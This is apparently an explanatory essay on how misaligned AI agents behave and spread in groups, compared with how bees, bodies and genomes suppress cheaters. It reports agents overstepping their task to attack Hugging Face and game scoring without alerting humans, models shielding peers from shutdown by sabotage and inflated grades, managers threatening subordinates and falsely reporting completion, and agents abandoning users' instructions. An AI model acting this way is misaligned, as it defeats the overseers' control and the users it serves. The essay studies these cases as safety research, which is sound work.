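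### The July 2026 OpenAI incident

To test how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each one a piece of software to break into, and allowed each to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI intended every agent to work alone, but about 1,200 came to share a message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

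Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they were allowed to use could not give them what they needed. They worked together on other ways to get a passing score, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Early on 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part. After one of them reported a breakthrough, the share soon rose above 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some may have taken part only briefly.

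The sudden rise looks like a population passing its critical mass. But the agents had also just learned that the attack was working, so the timing alone does not show that they were copying one another. Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and label the motives they expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
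| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. Taken at face value, the labels suggest that most agents joined because the attack served their own aim, which nearly all of them shared.

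### One refusal, one veto and no reports

Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused outright after recognising that another agent's activity was malicious. A second kept taking part but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risk was too great.

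A third agent could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but it first asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access, and the third agent dropped the idea. The objection probably worked because the third agent had invited it and the group already had a custom of respecting vetoes.

Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some thought reporting was not their task. Others noted that they had no user to tell and did not look for another way to reach a human. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, which meant appealing to the group that was carrying out the attack.

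Reporting is a best-shot task, since one clear report might have been enough to alert OpenAI. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been 95 per cent. So either a typical agent's chance was lower than 1 in 400, or the agents shared a disposition not to report, as copies of one model might. If they shared that disposition, adding more copies would hardly help. An obvious reporting channel might help, but outside researchers cannot test this on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI has deactivated it.

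No agent stopped the attack. It faded on 12 July, when many runs ended at once for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### The rules that the agents did enforce

The rules the agents cared about were mostly their own. They developed conventions on the board for claiming shared work, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, and they sometimes objected when others ignored these conventions. One agent found that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its request to wait. It concluded that the culprit was reckless or malicious and decided to post a veto. After cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys and signed a total of 429 messages so that others could check who had sent them.

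Wijk and colleagues did not notice the free riding that game theory predicts among selfish agents. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had little left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer reasoned that it should honour the commitment. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can sustain a harmful norm as easily as a useful one, and here social pressure alone seems to have been enough to sustain the norm.

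A few agents had far more influence than the rest. While it was active, one coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

### Why this was not a test of an aligned majority

The incident does not show what an aligned majority would do about a minority it knew to be misaligned. Most of the agents on the board had found it while looking for ways to cheat, so the 90 per cent who joined came from a group that was already breaking the rules. Tens of thousands of other agents never came across the board, so they had no chance to object or report it.

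The group also had little diversity, with about 95 per cent of the agents running on a single internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model had trained while agents were already using an earlier unintended message board, so it may have learned that such boards were useful. The agents ran without the safeguards and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which might explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions.

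Many agents faced impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to cheat that they may not have in ordinary work. The hacking test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into with the permitted flaw.

The counts are also somewhat uncertain. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

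### Teammates that argue and teammates that change their minds

A controlled test can separate the influence of peers from that of the task. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes such a test by Check Point, a cybersecurity company. An agent in a simulated finance team had to produce a report that required a file from a forbidden folder. To follow the rule, it had to say it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read messages from ten teammates, all scripted by Check Point.

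| What the teammates did | Violations without it | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that a brief look would do less harm than the delay | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One teammate changed its mind | 33% | 48% |
| Eight teammates changed their minds | 44% | 98% |

In the last two rows, teammates first agreed with the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and did not ask the agent to do the same. When teammates insisted, they also claimed that several of them had already read the file, yet violations fell. Perhaps open persuasion made the agent wary, while a teammate's change of mind did not look like an attempt to influence it.

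Suppose the hundred purchasing agents are allowed to buy only from approved suppliers. If five misaligned agents argued for an exception, they might strengthen the others' resistance. They could do more damage by endorsing the rule and later mentioning that they had bought from unapproved suppliers.

The strongest effect, however, required eight teammates out of ten, a large majority. Check Point also tested only one model and deliberately chose a situation in which that model was undecided, so a firmer agent might have been harder to sway. Because the teammates followed a script, the test could not show whether one agent's lapse would spread through the whole group.

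The agent committed more than 400 violations and never gave a teammate as the reason. The motives stated in the OpenAI transcripts may therefore understate how much the agents influenced one another.

### Whether agents pay to punish free riders

An agent that doesn't copy another agent's rule-breaking may still do nothing to stop it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would give up their own resources to punish free riders. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each agent received 20 tokens and joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Agents in the group with sanctions then received another 20 tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens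 from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target 1.

Punishment was cheap in this game. If all seven agents were in the same group, one that contributed nothing would end up with about 15.4 more tokens than if it had contributed everything. The other six could wipe out that gain by spending one token each, which would take 18 tokens from the free rider (defined here as an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer). Most models still preferred rewards to punishment. The figures for people come from a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues with a similar design.

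| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders | Ratio of punishment to reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Llama and GPT-4o agents had little reason to punish, because none of them was a free rider. The o1-preview result is more informative, because about half of those agents' contributions counted as free riding, yet they used rewards about 12 times as much as punishment. Some free riders may have been impossible to punish, though, because o1-preview agents chose the group with sanctions only 48 per cent of the time. Rewards are a poor substitute for punishment in this game, for the same reason that bonuses could not sustain the shared list of dishonest sellers.

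The three models in this table that free ride the most were all trained to reason at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not by itself make models cooperate. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the instructions did not tell the agents what to aim for. An owner could instruct an agent to contribute and to punish others that don't.

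### Whether agents protect the peers they are meant to judge

Agents may also shield an offender. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that every model tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. The models, which included GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, introduced deliberate errors into their answers, changed settings to disable a shutdown, pretended to be aligned, and copied out model weights. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), models that had to grade a peer inflated its score to save it from shutdown, and behaved differently when they thought someone was watching.

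*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, supports the main finding. But the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as an agent that might be shut down, which looks more like a general reluctance to harm colleagues than solidarity among AIs.

Whatever its cause, the tendency to protect peers makes peer monitoring less reliable. Both studies found that models were more protective of peers they had worked well with. In the lasting institutions that Ostrom studied, monitors were often users of the shared resource, but AI agents that have cooperated for a long time might judge one another most leniently. Market operators could instead choose monitors that have never dealt with the agents they assess, and avoid telling them what penalty will follow. It is less clear whether models would cover for a peer they had caught cheating, since a peer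 at risk of shutdown has not necessarily broken a rule.

Giving an agent authority over another can produce the opposite problem. In *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, where one model managed another, every non-Anthropic model tested escalated to threatening its subordinate. Grok and Gemini also lied that the task was complete. Anthropic's models did neither, but they were much more aggressive towards peers that seemed to be obstructing them.

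### Claude agents that mistook colleagues for saboteurs

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model were told to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The agents kept getting in each other's way, quickly assumed that the obstruction was deliberate, and retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts, shut down one another's programs and planted hostile code that appeared to come from another agent.

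All three agents had started out following their instructions, so the initial suspicions were all false alarms. This is the extreme case of the base-rate problem, in which there are no deviants to find. The agents then sabotaged each other in retaliation, which gave each of them better grounds for suspecting the others.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With the more capable Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had first locked out the rest. Agents agreed to a truce once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. Many then apologised, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to intervene, which no agent did in the OpenAI incident.

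Peaceful agreement among the agents did not always serve their users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their own users' instructions. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language.

Anthropic also tested whether agents can tell whom to believe. In one test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but it could notice that the liar's reports contradicted the others. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

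In another test, the facts shared by all four agents in a group pointed to the wrong choice, while facts known only to individual members pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running other models managed only 17 to 36 per cent, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

If only one purchasing agent has seen a colleague take a bribe, it would face the same difficulty. It has to recognise that its information matters, and the others have to believe it over what they already think they know. Anthropic warns that making agents generally more sceptical would help them resist liars but make them less likely to listen to a lone agent that is right.

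## How organisms, insect colonies and genomes suppress cheaters

Almost none of the agents in the OpenAI incident acted against an attack they recognised as outside their task. Honeybee workers, by contrast, undo one common form of cheating within hours. Biologists call this policing, meaning that group members act to remove the gains a cheater would make. A cheater here is any member that spreads in a way that harms the group, whether or not it has intentions. Unlike a fine, policing doesn't require the group to identify the cheater or find something the cheater would mind losing. Bodies and genomes also suppress cheaters, but by different means.

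### Why honeybee workers destroy one another's eggs

Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Males therefore have one set of genes, from their mother, while females have two, one from the queen and one from their father.

Natural selection favours a behaviour if it increases the number of copies of the genes behind it, including copies in relatives. What matters is therefore how likely a male in the colony is to carry a copy of a gene picked at random from the worker. Suppose the queen has mated equally with *m* unrelated males:

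- **The queen's son.** The worker got the gene from the queen with probability 1/2, and the queen passes it to any given son with probability 1/2. The chance is 1/4.
- **Another worker.** If the gene came from the queen, the other worker has it with probability 1/2. If it came from the father, she has it only if she has the same father, with probability 1/*m*. The chance is 1/4 + 1/(2*m*).
- **Another worker's son.** His mother passes on half her genes, so the chance is 1/8 + 1/(4*m*).

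A worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons if 1/4 > 1/8 + 1/(4*m*), where *m* is the number of males the queen has mated with. This is true when *m* > 2. A worker's relatedness to another worker's son is 0.375 if the queen has one mate and 0.15 if she has ten. Her relatedness to her own son is always 1/2, so each worker has a genetic interest in laying eggs even when the other workers have a genetic interest in destroying them.

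Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so workers should police one another's reproduction. In *Worker policing in the honeybee* (1989), Ratnieks and Visscher reported experiments in which workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. Visscher reported in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees* (1996) that workers allow fewer than 1 in 100 of those eggs to develop.

Visscher also used an enzyme marker to tell workers' eggs from the queen's in four bee colonies. After correcting for eggs that other workers had already destroyed, he estimated that workers laid about 7 per cent of the male eggs, though the data are consistent with 4 to 14 per cent. Yet only about 1 in 1,000 adult males is a worker's son. When Visscher placed worker-laid eggs in colonies with a queen, the number remaining halved about every 27 minutes. About 0.01 per cent of workers lay eggs, or three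 or four bees in a colony of 35,000.

### How policing reduces attempts to cheat

Relatedness alone cannot explain why so few workers lay. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many would do so without policing. If too many workers lay eggs and too few work, the colony rears fewer young, so laying stops paying at some point. In a large colony, that point comes when a share

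(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

of the workers lay eggs, where *r* is the relatedness between workers. This gives 14 per cent for a queen with one mate, 33 per cent for two and 54 per cent for ten. In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, where policing stops, about 40 per cent of workers lay. With a queen and policing, the figure is between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent.

Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004) attribute the difference to "acquiescence". Policing removes most of the benefit of laying eggs, while the colony still loses the work that the layer would have done, so selection favours workers that don't try. *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006), which compares nine wasp species and the honeybee, supports this. Fewer workers laid eggs in species whose colonies destroyed such eggs more effectively. In colonies with a queen, laying was more common in species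 with more closely related workers. The relationship reversed in colonies without a queen, as expected if kinship restrains workers only where policing does not.

Selection over many generations produces this reduction, so workers do not have to learn from losing their eggs. Policing purchasing agents in the same way would remove the proceeds of fraud immediately, but it would reduce attempts only if the agents, their owners or their developers responded to the lost gains.

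Control over resources can also prevent cheating. A female bee larva generally passes on more of her genes by becoming a queen, and about half of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could choose. Only about 0.01 per cent do, because adult workers decide which larvae get enough food. In *Melipona* bees, queens and workers are the same size and develop in identical sealed cells, so the adults cannot control which larvae become queens. Up to 20 per cent of females do, and the workers kill the surplus queens after they emerge. The colony survives, but it has wasted the food it gave them and lost the work they would have done.

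### When policing pays for the whole colony

The rule about more than two mates predicts a good deal but leaves many species unexplained. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that across 90 species of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons make up 0.14 per cent of males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent where workers are more closely related to one another's sons. However, Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, had found no such effect across 50 species, and argued that researchers had neglected the harm worker reproduction does to the colony.

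Common wasp workers eat eggs laid by other workers. In *Convergent evolution of worker policing by egg eating*, Foster and Ratnieks (2001) found that 4 of 120 worker-laid eggs remained after an hour, compared with 106 of 120 queen-laid eggs. Relatedness between workers was about 0.5, the value expected when a queen has two mates. At that value, workers are as closely related to other workers' sons as to the queen's, so they suggest that policing evolved in this species because the colony benefits from less conflict.

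Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, calculated how such benefits interact with relatedness. Let *p*(*z*) be the share of males that are the queen's sons when a share *z* of workers police, and *e*(*z*) the colony's output relative to a colony without policing. A rare, dominant gene for policing first appears in colonies where either the queen or one of her *m* mates carries it, so half of the workers or 1/*m* of them have it. It spreads if

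½[*p*(1/*m*) + *p*(½)] × *e*(1/*m*) × *e*(½) > 2 − *e*(½) − [1 − *p*(1/*m*)] × *e*(1/*m*).

If policing does not affect output, every *e* is 1 and the condition reduces to *p*(½) > *p*(1/*m*), which again means more than two mates. But small changes in output can reverse the result. Suppose the queen's share of males rises evenly from 50 per cent when no workers police to 90 per cent when all do, and any amount of policing changes output by the same percentage:

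| Mates | Relatedness to another worker's son (queen's son: 0.25) | Policing spreads if it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | raises output by more than 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.25 | raises output at all |
| 3 | 0.208 | lowers output by less than 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.15 | lowers output by less than 3.0% |

The theory is hard to refute because few studies have measured these effects on output. Olejarz and colleagues note that biologists have found policing in every species they have studied whose queens mate with more than one male, which counts as support for the relatedness argument. Biologists have also found policing in about 20 per cent of species whose queens mate with only one male, and they tend to explain those cases by efficiency.

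Policing may also depend on practical conditions such as colony size and nest layout. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers of the ant *Camponotus floridanus* start to destroy one another's eggs only once the colony is large, although their relatedness never changes. In one red honey ant colony whose queen had mated several times, 12 of 18 males were sons of workers. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* suggests, as one explanation, that egg-laying workers may escape notice because this species' large nests have many rooms with only a few workers in each.

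### Cells that depend on one body

Natural selection favours cooperation more strongly among the cells of an animal's body than among bees, because the cells all descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes apart from new mutations. Only sperm and eggs contribute to the next generation, so most cells have no descendants after the body dies, and a cell that harms the body by multiplying usually destroys its own lineage too.

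Starting each generation from a single cell also prevents cheaters from accumulating. If an animal grew from a clump of its parent's cells, a fast-dividing mutant could travel in the clump and become more common in each generation. An animal that grows from one cell inherits a mutation in every cell or in none. A harmful mutation present in every cell damages the whole body, so selection can remove it.

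But mutations still arise during an animal's life, and some make a cell divide when it should not. Cancer results from selection among such cells. The body has several defences. Cells repair damaged DNA, and if the damage is too great, a protein called p53 can stop them from dividing or trigger programmed cell death. Immune cells kill many abnormal cells that survive. A cancer has to get past these defences to grow, and about half of human cancers have a mutation in TP53, the gene for p53.

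Having several defences helps because a cell must lose more than one to become cancerous. Suppose a cancer needs three particular mutations, and each cell has an independent one-in-a-million chance of having each. Among 30 trillion cells, about 30 million would have the first mutation, but the chance that any cell had all three would be about 1 in 30,000. But the defences don't fail independently for long. If the first mutation makes a cell multiply, many more cells will need only two further mutations. The same would be true of a misaligned agent that could copy itself after getting past one safeguard.

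Large animals get far less cancer than their number of cells would suggest, a puzzle called Peto's paradox after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who pointed it out in the 1970s. An elephant has perhaps 70 times as many cells as a person. If each cell carried the same risk and people had a 20 per cent lifetime chance of cancer, an elephant's chance would be 1 − 0.8^70, or almost 100 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of elephants seem to die of cancer. Some recent comparisons do find more cancer in larger species, but the increase is much smaller than their extra cells would imply.

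Elephants may resist cancer partly because they inherit roughly 20 copies of the gene TP53 from each parent, while humans inherit one. In laboratory tests, elephant blood cells exposed to radiation self-destructed about twice as often as human ones. Most of the extra copies are incomplete, though, and it is unclear how much each contributes. Whales are larger still and have no comparable set of copies, so they must rely on other defences.

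The earlier calculation showed that if any one agent can cause a disaster, each agent must be safer as their number grows. Large animals such as elephants seem to have met this requirement by making each cell safer. Their cells can have a low threshold for suicide because losing a healthy cell hardly matters. Similarly, an operator could shut down a software agent at the first sign of trouble and start a fresh copy, provided that interrupting its work did little harm.

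### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A cancer lineage usually ends when its host dies, but a few cancers survive because their living cells spread to new hosts. Canine transmissible venereal tumour spreads between dogs during mating, and its cells descend from a dog that lived thousands of years ago. Tasmanian devils have two transmissible facial cancers, which spread through bites. The first, reported in 1996, has greatly reduced the species' numbers. Several kinds of shellfish also have transmissible cancers.

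Such cancers have to survive in a body whose immune system would normally reject another animal's cells. The first devil cancer does so partly by reducing the surface molecules that identify its cells as foreign.

The Cape honeybee is a similar case among insects. Its workers can produce daughters without mating, so a successful line of cheaters can persist without a queen. These workers imitate a queen's chemical signals and so become the dominant egg-layers in colonies of another subspecies, according to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe other ways that workers evade policing. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing, and bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen that would have eaten their eggs.

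### The parliament of genes

Genes can also spread at the expense of the body that carries them. A gene normally reaches half of an animal's offspring. Some genes, called selfish genetic elements, reach more than half even though they reduce the number of offspring the animal has. In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that the rest of the genome would usually suppress such genes, an idea he called the "parliament of genes". Most other genes gain nothing from this bias and leave fewer copies when the animal has fewer offspring, so selection favours any of them that suppress it. Because these other genes far outnumber the selfish ones, a suppressor is likely to arise among them.

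Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned the argument into a model. A "trait distorter" alters some trait of the animal, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, in a way that increases its own transmission. It reaches a share (1 + *t*)/2 of the offspring of an animal with one copy, and reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *c*. Without a suppressor, it spreads if

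*c* < *t*(1 − *c*).

A distorter that reaches 75 per cent of offspring (*t* = 0.5) therefore spreads as long as it eliminates less than a third of them. A suppressor elsewhere in the genome, which reduces fertility by a fraction *s* when active, spreads if *s* < *c*. If *s* is 1 per cent, selection favours suppressing a distorter that eliminates 10 per cent of offspring, but not one that eliminates 0.5 per cent.

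Weak distorters, which do little harm, therefore persist, while strong ones are suppressed. In the model, the stronger a distorter is, the faster suppressors eliminate it. Selection among distorters usually favours stronger distortion because it increases transmission, so a tolerated distorter tends to become strong enough that selection favours suppressing it.

Scott and West then allowed new distorters and suppressors to keep arising. If a fraction θ of the genome would benefit from distorting a trait by an amount *k*, the average distortion over evolutionary time is approximately

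*k* × θ/(1 − θ) × (rate of new distorters per gene)/(rate of new suppressors per gene).

They estimate that θ is about 0.04 for human genes that would benefit from an excess of daughters. If distorters and suppressors arise at equal rates, the average distortion is about 4 per cent of *k*. Genome size makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion. But if suppressors are ten times harder to produce than distorters, the average rises to about 42 per cent of *k*.

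Suppressors of selfish genes can be common, as they are in fruit flies. *Segregation Distorter* is a group of linked fruit fly genes that destroys sperm carrying the rival chromosome. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, crossed a strong version of it with 88 susceptible strains descended from wild flies. Without suppressors, all the offspring inherited it. In 74 of the strains, fewer than 90 per cent did. Males with one powerful suppressor had about twice as many offspring as those without it (225 against 104), which would help the suppressor spread.

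This supports Leigh's general argument more than the details of the model, which excludes drivers that gain by killing sperm instead of altering a trait. Suppressors are also common in some populations without the driver, so some may not have spread in response to it. Suppression does not always succeed. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that have remained in natural populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years, without taking over or disappearing.

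### Shared weights, different owners

Copies of one AI model share their weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, much as the cells of a body share their genes. But shared genes reduce conflict because natural selection favours genes that help copies of themselves in relatives. Nothing similar makes one copy of a model value another's success. Two purchasing agents that run on the same model but work for rival firms have instructions that give them opposing aims.

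Close kinship makes worker bees less inclined to lay eggs, but a worker with many half-sisters has more to gain from destroying their eggs than one with only full sisters. A mixed population of agents might therefore police better than a uniform one, as long as enough of its members lose from the same kind of cheating. A body can recognise some cancer cells because they have changed, but when misalignment comes from the weights that a uniform population shares, every copy has the flaw and there is no healthy majority to detect it.

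Restarting agents from a trusted copy resembles the way an organism starts from a single cell. It would remove an infection stored in an agent's files, such as the self-spreading texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, but every new copy would inherit any flaw in the weights.

Common fate probably matters more than common descent. A suppressor gene spreads because it shares a body with the distorter and bears the full loss of offspring the distorter causes. If the owners of the hundred purchasing agents shared the loss from a fraudulent order, each would bear only a hundredth of it. Selfish agents would therefore leave the work of stopping it to others, as they do with the shared list of dishonest sellers and with punishment.

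If one firm owned all hundred agents, it would bear the whole loss and have good reason to stop the order. The biological examples are therefore a better guide to agents within one firm than to a market of many firms. A market operator that had to refund every fraudulent order would be in a similar position, but it would also have a reason to deny that an order was fraudulent.

With five misaligned agents among a hundred, θ is 0.05, and Scott and West's formula gives an average distortion of about 5 per cent of *k* if each agent is equally likely to produce an attack or a defence. This estimate is too optimistic for a market, because a successful suppressor spreads automatically through a genome's descendants, while a new defence protects only the firms that install it. A low average can also include periods when an attack has no defence, and a single catastrophic attack could succeed during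 one of them.

### Leaving the group and passing inspection

Policing works best when a cheater can't survive or reproduce outside the group. Few ordinary worker bees could start their own colony, and nearly all cancers die with their host. AI agents, however, can often leave their group. An owner can rename an agent or move it to another market, and an agent with enough access might copy itself to other computers, as in *Ecology of AI Agents*. Transmissible cancers suggest that a cheater's ability to move can matter more than how much damage it does in its first group. Hosting agents on computers they can't leave and sharing records between markets would limit a cheater's prospects elsewhere. Whether escaped agents would outcompete aligned ones depends on what the wider market rewards.

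Low-effort inspection is the easiest condition to recreate. A worker bee only has to examine an egg, which stays in its cell and appears to carry a chemical sign of whether a queen or a worker laid it. She doesn't have to watch 35,000 others or work out which of them laid it. Policing stops once the egg hatches since, as Visscher notes, workers do not distinguish workers' larvae from queens' larvae. The equivalent for purchasing agents would be to check every payment before releasing it, which would work even if a dishonest agent changed its name after each attempt.

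The check need not be very accurate if its mistakes do little harm. In the test on common wasps, 116 of the 120 worker-laid eggs disappeared within an hour, as did 14 of the 120 queen-laid ones. Suppose that workers removed all of these. At the same rates, in a colony where 70 of 1,000 eggs came from workers, as in Visscher's honeybees, they would destroy about 68 worker-laid eggs and 109 queen-laid ones. Most of the eggs destroyed would be legitimate, but a queen can replace them easily. A market could accept a similar error rate if it only asked the buyer to confirm a suspicious order, but not if it cancelled urgent deliveries or expelled the agent.

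Inspection fails when a cheater can imitate the sign that inspectors rely on, as Cape honeybees do. A compromised agent keeps its valid credentials, so anyone inspecting its payments would have to check something harder to forge, such as whether the goods exist and the owner wanted them. Inspection also comes too late for some harmful acts. If an agent has already sent a secret to an outsider, destroying the message doesn't remove the gain.

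## Whether misaligned agents outcompete aligned ones

Aligned agents and misaligned agents that evade inspection both need customers and capital to grow. Owners tend to copy agents that earn a lot and replace those that earn little. Unless a sudden catastrophe comes first, a misaligned minority will therefore spread or fade depending on which kind of agent grows faster.

If the misaligned agents' business grows faster than everyone else's by a constant rate *d* per month, the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares rises by *d* every month. The number of months in which the misaligned share rises from *a* to *b* is

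(1/*d*) × ln[*b*(1 − *a*) / (*a*(1 − *b*))].

A minority with 1 per cent of the business and an edge of 2 per cent a month needs about 230 months, or 19 years, to reach half. With an edge of 10 per cent, it needs about 46 months. If the five misaligned purchasing agents start with 5 per cent of the business, the times are:

| Monthly edge | Months to reach a third | Months to reach half |
|---|---|---|
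| 0.5% | 450 | 589 |
| 2% | 113 | 147 |
| 10% | 23 | 29 |

An edge may not last that long. If the five misaligned agents have a 10 per cent edge for a year and then lose it, their share rises to about 15 per cent and stays there. A market can also cancel a small edge, such as 2 per cent, by shutting out 2 per cent of the misaligned agents' business every month.

Misaligned agents can persist even if their business grows more slowly than that of aligned agents. Suppose it grows 2 per cent a month more slowly, but attackers or faulty updates make 0.1 per cent of the aligned business misaligned every month. The misaligned share then settles at 0.1/2, or 5 per cent.

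The alignment tax is the performance or growth that an agent gives up by keeping to its constraints. Its effect on *d* depends on how the market works. If agents grow by reinvesting a profit of 5 per cent a month, a tax of a tenth of that profit slows an aligned agent's growth to 4.5 per cent, so *d* is only half a percentage point. If every customer buys from the cheapest agent, an aligned agent could lose all its customers at once when the tax raises its prices by 1 per cent. Misaligned agents also lose some growth, for example through the effort of hiding what they do, so *d* depends on the difference between their losses and the alignment tax.

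### The case that agents with fewer constraints win

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish AI agents. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this. The argument has four main premises:

1. AI agents meet the three conditions for natural selection. They vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others.
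2. Competition between companies and between countries will push people to give agents more autonomy and check them less, so selection will shape agents more than their designers' intentions do.
3. Agents with weaker constraints will usually do better because they have more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that a law-abiding agent can, and more.
4. The mechanisms that make people cooperate, such as reciprocity and kinship, will not protect humans from AIs, because humans will eventually have little to offer them.

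A few responsible developers therefore cannot solve the problem, because other developers' less altruistic agents will outcompete theirs. Hendrycks calls the scenario speculative and accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish which traits will spread. Hendrycks's own candidates include being useful to the user, merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off and gaining power. A purchasing agent that steals from its owner won't be copied much if the owner notices.

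The third premise holds only if nobody reacts to the extra options. If suppliers know that an agent will break contracts whenever it can get away with it, they may demand payment in advance or refuse to deal with it. The premise is therefore most likely to hold where such tendencies are hardest to detect. Hendrycks expects the successful agents to hide them, and compares these agents with Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests.

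The fourth premise is about relations between AIs and humans and matters less for competition among agents. Hendrycks thinks reciprocity could well emerge within a community of AIs, and aligned agents could use it too. One remedy Hendrycks proposes, an "AI Leviathan", relies on this. It is a coalition of AIs, backed by humans, that restrains any member trying to seize power. It would fail if one agent were stronger than all the others combined, or if the coalition turned against humans.

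### Whether aligned agents can copy the winning strategy

The main reply to this argument is that aligned agents can do whatever works for misaligned ones. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines the idea that a group of humans could match any strategy an unaligned AI with similar resources could use to gain influence over the long-run future. The humans' influence has to be flexible, meaning they can decide later what to do with it.

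Suppose the five misaligned purchasing agents hold 5 per cent of the market's capital. The other 95 agents could form 19 groups of five, and each group could copy whatever the misaligned five do to grow. By symmetry, each of the 20 groups can then expect to end up with a twentieth of the market. Misaligned goals give an agent no advantage if agents do best by earning money, building better tools and guarding against attack, whatever their goals.

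Christiano also discusses ways in which the assumption can fail:

- It may be easier to build AIs, and institutions, that pursue something easy to check, such as sales, than ones that pursue what people really want.
- Agents with simple goals may find it easier to coordinate.
- Humans have to survive, and to avoid manipulation, if they are to decide later how to use their resources. An unaligned AI may not have this weakness.
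- Some values may be easier to argue for than others.
- An agent that cares less about destruction can gain by threatening it.
- Some people may not compete for long-run influence at all, or may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

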